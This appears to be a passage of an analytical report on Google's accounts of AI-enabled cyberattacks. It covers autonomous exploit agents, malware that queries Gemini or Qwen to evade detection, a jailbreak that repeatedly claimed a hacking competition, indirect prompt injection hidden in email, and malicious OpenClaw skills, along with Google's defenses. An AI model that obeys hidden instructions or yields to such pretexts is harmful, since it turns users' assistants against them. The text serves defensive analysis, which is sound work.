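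The whole campaign took less than six hours, and SecurityBrief Asia reported that this included planning and building it. The agents stood out for how quickly they combined hacking techniques and how little help they needed. CyberInsider noted that Google saw nothing new in the techniques themselves.

Press accounts differ on what Google had still not seen. SiliconANGLE reported that Google had observed no fully autonomous attacks on real targets. CyberInsider reported more narrowly that Google had seen no system that both discovers and exploits zero-days without human involvement. The difference matters for the next report, which came ten weeks later.

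In that report, Google described what its analysts believed was the first cyberattack that AI had run from beginning to end. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explained that the system compared versions of widely used software from before and after a security fix, worked out what flaw the fix had removed, wrote an exploit and launched it. Data on the hackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google inferred from comments in the code that the hackers spoke Russian, but it did not name a group or a state.

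"Without a human in the loop" means that nobody had to direct the intrusion while it was happening. People still built the system, and a configuration file contained instructions for the user on where to enter access keys for AI services. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reported that the system exploited flaws that already had fixes, not zero-days, so it threatened organizations that had not yet installed the fixes. The attack therefore goes beyond SiliconANGLE's account of what Google had seen in September, but does not contradict CyberInsider's narrower statement.

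This system is still much stronger evidence of a new phase than Google had in November 2025. It wrote working exploits and used them, whereas PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a device. It also fulfilled Google's prediction of greater autonomy, though not in the form Google had emphasized, which was malware that changes itself on a victim's computer. In the most serious cases of 2026, hackers used agents to find and attack targets.

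Google described the threat in stronger terms as the evidence grew. In February, it had seen no "revolutionary paradigm shifts" from AI-enabled malware. By the end of October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) was offering advice on "a new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions". In November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" while promoting a Google security product that uses Gemini. Google has a commercial reason to describe the threat dramatically, so the details of each case are better evidence of how serious it is than these phrases.

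Some of those details are less alarming. Otto reported that the automated tools were noisy and left investigators plenty of traces. After the makers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably generated them.

The most worrying number in Otto's article is Google's count of exploited zero-days, which rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month earlier in 2026, and then to 22 in August. AI may well have contributed, but the count includes zero-days that people found without AI, and one exceptional month is too little to establish a trend.

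## What Google said it did in response

In January 2025, Google described its response to the misuse of Gemini only in general terms. It said it had disrupted hackers who misused the assistant and had used what it learned to improve its products. It reported closing the channels on which DRAGONBRIDGE had posted AI-generated videos, but did not mention closing any Gemini accounts.

In the November report, Google added a note headed "Mitigations" to seven of the cases. In each, Google said it had disabled accounts, projects or other assets tied to the activity and had strengthened "both classifiers and the model itself". Classifiers are separate models that screen prompts or replies for misuse. Strengthening the model itself, or model hardening, means training it further to refuse harmful requests.

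The notes are more specific than anything in the January report, but they are so alike that readers learn little about each case. All seven end with the claim that Gemini can now refuse to help with "these types of attacks". This is hard to take literally, because the influence operations had asked for research, articles and translations, and UNC1069 for Spanish-language excuses for rescheduling meetings. A model that refused all such requests would be nearly useless to everyone else. Google may have meant that its systems now recognize something particular about these groups' prompts, but it did not explain.

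Google seems to have written the notes from a template. In February 2026, it put a single note under its account of four groups' coding work. The note repeats November's note on TEMP.Zagros almost word for word, including the statement that Google had disrupted the hackers by exploiting their "operational security failures". TEMP.Zagros had made such a mistake by pasting its server's address into Gemini, but in February Google described no similar mistake by the four groups.

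By May 2026 the notes had disappeared. The summary of that month's report mentions only one measure against the abuse of Gemini, disabling malicious accounts. A short post published with the report, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, lists all three measures.

### What each measure can stop

Once Google has detected misuse and GTIG has linked the account to a group it tracks, Google disables the account and any related projects. This ends the group's current work on Google's services, even if its prompts look innocent, and has almost no effect on honest users as long as Google has identified the right account.

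Hackers can get around a disabled account by opening a new one, which China-linked groups had begun trying to automate. Some malware developers also plan for losing access. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that Google described in May 2026, sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen and follows its directions on where to tap or swipe. Its operators can replace its Gemini access keys remotely, so disabling one key may not stop it for long. Google disabled the assets behind PROMPTSPY and also relied on the malware scanner built into most Android phones.

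Google also cannot simply close a customer's account to stop an intruder who has broken into it. SecurityBrief described an intruder who used an exposed access key to get into an organization's cloud systems, switched on AI services there and requested more computing power to run them.

Classifiers can catch people whom GTIG has never identified, because they assess the request rather than the person. But some harmful requests look ordinary. HONESTCUE, malware that Google first saw in September 2025, prompts Gemini to write a short program that downloads and runs a file, as plenty of legitimate software does. Google acknowledged that the request was not malicious in itself and was unlikely to seem so to anyone who didn't know about the malware. A classifier strict enough to block it would also block requests from many ordinary programmers.

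Model hardening could work on requests that no filter was designed to catch, if the model learns what makes a request harmful rather than a list of forbidden phrases. It can still fail when a user lies convincingly, like the one who claimed to be in a hacking competition. Refusals also don't necessarily drive hackers away. The Chinese group UNC795 used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research, even though Gemini refused to help it build things that broke Google's rules.

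Both classifiers and hardening can make Gemini less useful to honest users. Google raised this problem in its note on the competition case, writing that it was still working out how to balance usefulness with security. Refusing everyone who mentions a competition would block students and security professionals who are practicing legitimately, but accepting every such claim would let attackers get around a refusal with a single sentence. Google said it had since strengthened its classifiers and the model against such requests, but it did not say whether a real contestant would still get an answer.

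In December 2025, Google found criminals who had got chatbots, including Gemini, to write realistic instructions for routine computer repairs that included a harmful command. The criminals then shared the conversations through public links and bought advertisements to bring people to them. Google worked to block the content and restrict the advertising, because closing the criminals' accounts would not by itself protect people who had already found the instructions.

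### PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL

The two malware families that Google named as examples of just-in-time AI are a good test of these measures because only one depended on Gemini.

PROMPTFLUX carried a Gemini access key inside its code, so Google could cut off every copy that used the same key by disabling the assets behind the malware. Its requests, which openly asked for help avoiding antivirus software, also passed through Google's systems, where a classifier could examine them. The developer had set the malware to call the latest stable release of its chosen Gemini model, which Google thought would help it survive when older versions were retired. Because of that setting, any hardening of the model's refusals would also apply to the malware's requests automatically.

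Google was therefore well placed to disrupt PROMPTFLUX, although the developer could still have obtained another key or switched to another company's model. Because the malware was unfinished, disabling it did not show how well Google could stop an attack in progress.

PROMPTSTEAL was already in use against Ukraine, and none of the three measures could affect it. It sent its requests to Alibaba's Qwen model through Hugging Face, so Google had no account to close and no prompts to screen, and making Gemini refuse more often would have made no difference. Hugging Face could revoke the keys it used, which Google thought were probably stolen, but the malware had many spares. Qwen is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it elsewhere.

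Google attached no mitigation note to PROMPTSTEAL. That is reasonable, since the notes mostly describe changes to Google's own products, but it leaves a large gap in the response to the report's main finding, that attackers had begun deploying AI-enabled malware in real operations. The only malware with a note was one Google had not seen in any operation. QUIETVAULT has no note either, even though Gemini was among the AI assistants it tried to use on victims' computers.

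Google also did not report any action against APT41, which had asked Gemini for help with several hacking tools in August 2025. Google may have acted without saying so. It did report closing the accounts of UNC4899, a group that also had no note.

Monitoring Gemini can also help Google counter attackers outside Gemini, as the disruption of TEMP.Zagros showed. Leaving an account open may reveal more about an attack, but it also lets the account's owner keep getting help from Gemini, a trade-off Google did not discuss.

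### A white paper about a different problem

Google's November report referred readers to a white paper called "Advancing Gemini's Security Safeguards" for more detail on how Google protects Gemini. That is the title of a 2025 Google DeepMind blog post, which announced a paper called *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an AI model reads on a user's behalf. For instance, a user might ask Gemini to summarize their email, and one message might contain text telling it to send private information to a stranger. The user has no part in the attack, and the attacker does not control what the user types.

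Google DeepMind built an automated system that repeatedly attacks Gemini in realistic ways. The researchers first tested defenses that did not require retraining the model, such as classifiers and having the model check its own work. Those that did well against fixed attacks were much less effective against attacks that could adapt to them. They then trained Gemini on a large set of successful attacks, teaching it to ignore the hidden instruction and carry out the user's original request.

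Google DeepMind reported that the training made attacks succeed less often without significantly harming Gemini's performance on normal tasks. Because of the earlier failures, it warned that relying on defenses tested only against fixed attacks gives "a false sense of security". It also wrote that no model is completely immune and that it aimed to make attacks harder and more expensive.

These results are evidence about hidden instructions, but they are only weakly relevant to the hackers in Google's reports, because the user was the attacker in nearly all of those cases. Training Gemini to follow the user's request and ignore everyone else's does not help when the user is asking for hacking tools. It might not have stopped QUIETVAULT either, because that malware gave its instructions directly to the victim's AI assistant, much as the victim would have.

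The general method could still be useful against hostile users. Google could build a system that keeps rewording a harmful request or inventing new excuses for it, then train Gemini on the versions that work. The competition case was a simple adaptive attack because the user changed the story after a refusal. Gemini could learn to recognize that story and still comply when given a different one.

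The January report has the same mismatch. Its closing section refers to automated testing and links to Google's post *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, which is also about hidden instructions.

### How Google used its list of AI risks

Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) is a guide to building and running AI systems safely that includes a list of risks. In January, Google compared the misuse it saw against this list, and reported as its first key finding that there were no original or persistent attempts at the attacks it describes.

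Google did not repeat the test in November, although at least two of the November cases might have changed the result. The November report mentions SAIF only in a closing paragraph, almost unchanged from January, where Google describes it as "a conceptual framework to secure AI systems".

QUIETVAULT is the clearer of the two cases. It used AI tools on victims' computers to look for secrets, which is very close to the January report's example of an AI agent told to find and leak private data.

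The competition case is more debatable. In January, Google had defined jailbreaks as a type of prompt injection and dismissed the ones it saw as basic. The China-linked user's story was also basic, but the user kept reusing it for different tasks, which looks persistent. In May 2026, Google described similar false stories as "a simple form of prompt injection". If Google had applied January's test again, readers could have compared the two reports directly, and the result would probably have been less reassuring.

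Google used the list again in May 2026 to classify attacks on the software around AI models. One risk, "Insecure Integrated Component", covers systems that include compromised outside software. Another, "Rogue Actions", covers attackers who exploit an AI system's permissions to run commands or steal credentials.

The first example involved OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can extend with add-ons called skills. Attackers had distributed malicious packages disguised as skills, with hidden code that could run on the user's computer. In the second, a criminal group called TeamPCP said it had compromised several popular software projects, including LiteLLM, which connects programs to models from different AI companies. The group planted software that stole cloud keys and other credentials, and made money from them by partnering with extortion gangs.

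The label for compromised components fits both the OpenClaw and LiteLLM cases. "Rogue Actions" fits OpenClaw better, because in the LiteLLM case Google mostly described what thieves could do with a company's AI systems, not what TeamPCP had done with them. Still, both were real attacks of a kind Google had not reported in January 2025.

The OpenClaw case also led to a practical defense. VirusTotal now scans every skill published in OpenClaw's public marketplace, and the results determine whether a skill is approved, given a warning or blocked. The scans protect users whichever AI model their agent runs on.

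### Using AI to find and fix flaws

The November report's closing section also has a paragraph on two AI agents that Google built for defense. Big Sleep, which Google introduced in 2024, searches software for unknown flaws. CodeMender, which was still experimental, uses Gemini to repair critical ones. January's report included only a link to Big Sleep.

Google said that Big Sleep had helped find a flaw that attackers were about to use, and that GTIG was able to stop them first. Google did not name the flawed software or explain how it knew that an attack was close, so it is hard to judge how much Big Sleep contributed. Google gave no results for CodeMender.

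The two agents have an advantage over Gemini's safeguards because repairing a software flaw also protects people from attackers who use other AI models or none. But the agents address only attacks that depend on such flaws, so neither would have prevented the delivery of PROMPTSTEAL, which arrived as an email attachment.

Google used the same paragraph in February and May 2026, without adding new results. It still said it had introduced Big Sleep "last year", which was no longer true.

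By November 2026, Google was emphasizing automated repair much more. Mancini (2026), in *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*, described Google AI Threat Defense, a product that combines AI models with CodeMender's repairs and Mandiant's expertise. John Hultquist of GTIG argued that defenders would also have to use agents or risk falling behind.

This makes sense as a response to attacks that move faster than people can. But the automated attack Google reported that month relied on flaws that already had fixes. Writing fixes faster will not stop such attacks unless organizations also install them faster.

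### The missing figures

Neither 2025 report includes the number of accounts Google closed. The closest thing to a count in the November report is the statement that Google had disabled "this account" in UNC1069's case, which suggests a single one. Google also did not report how soon after the misuse began it found each account, or how many of the hackers came back.

The reports give no measurements for classifiers or model hardening either. The most useful figure would be the share of hostile requests that Gemini refused before and after each change. Google would also need to report how often Gemini wrongly refused honest users, because a model can easily refuse more hostile requests by refusing more requests of every kind.

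The February and May 2026 editions do not fill these gaps. SecurityBrief reported that Google had disrupted "several" of the campaigns described in the September edition, an unspecified number that may not include all of them.

In February, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed designed to copy Gemini's reasoning ability into another model. It wrote that its systems had recognized the campaign in real time and reduced the risk. Google gave no comparable figure for the hackers it described in the same report.

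Google may have good reasons to keep some details private, since attackers could use them to work out what it can detect. But totals and refusal rates would reveal much less than the prompts it has already published. Such measurements are also possible, since Google DeepMind tested how often attacks with hidden instructions succeeded and reported that hardening had lowered the rate.
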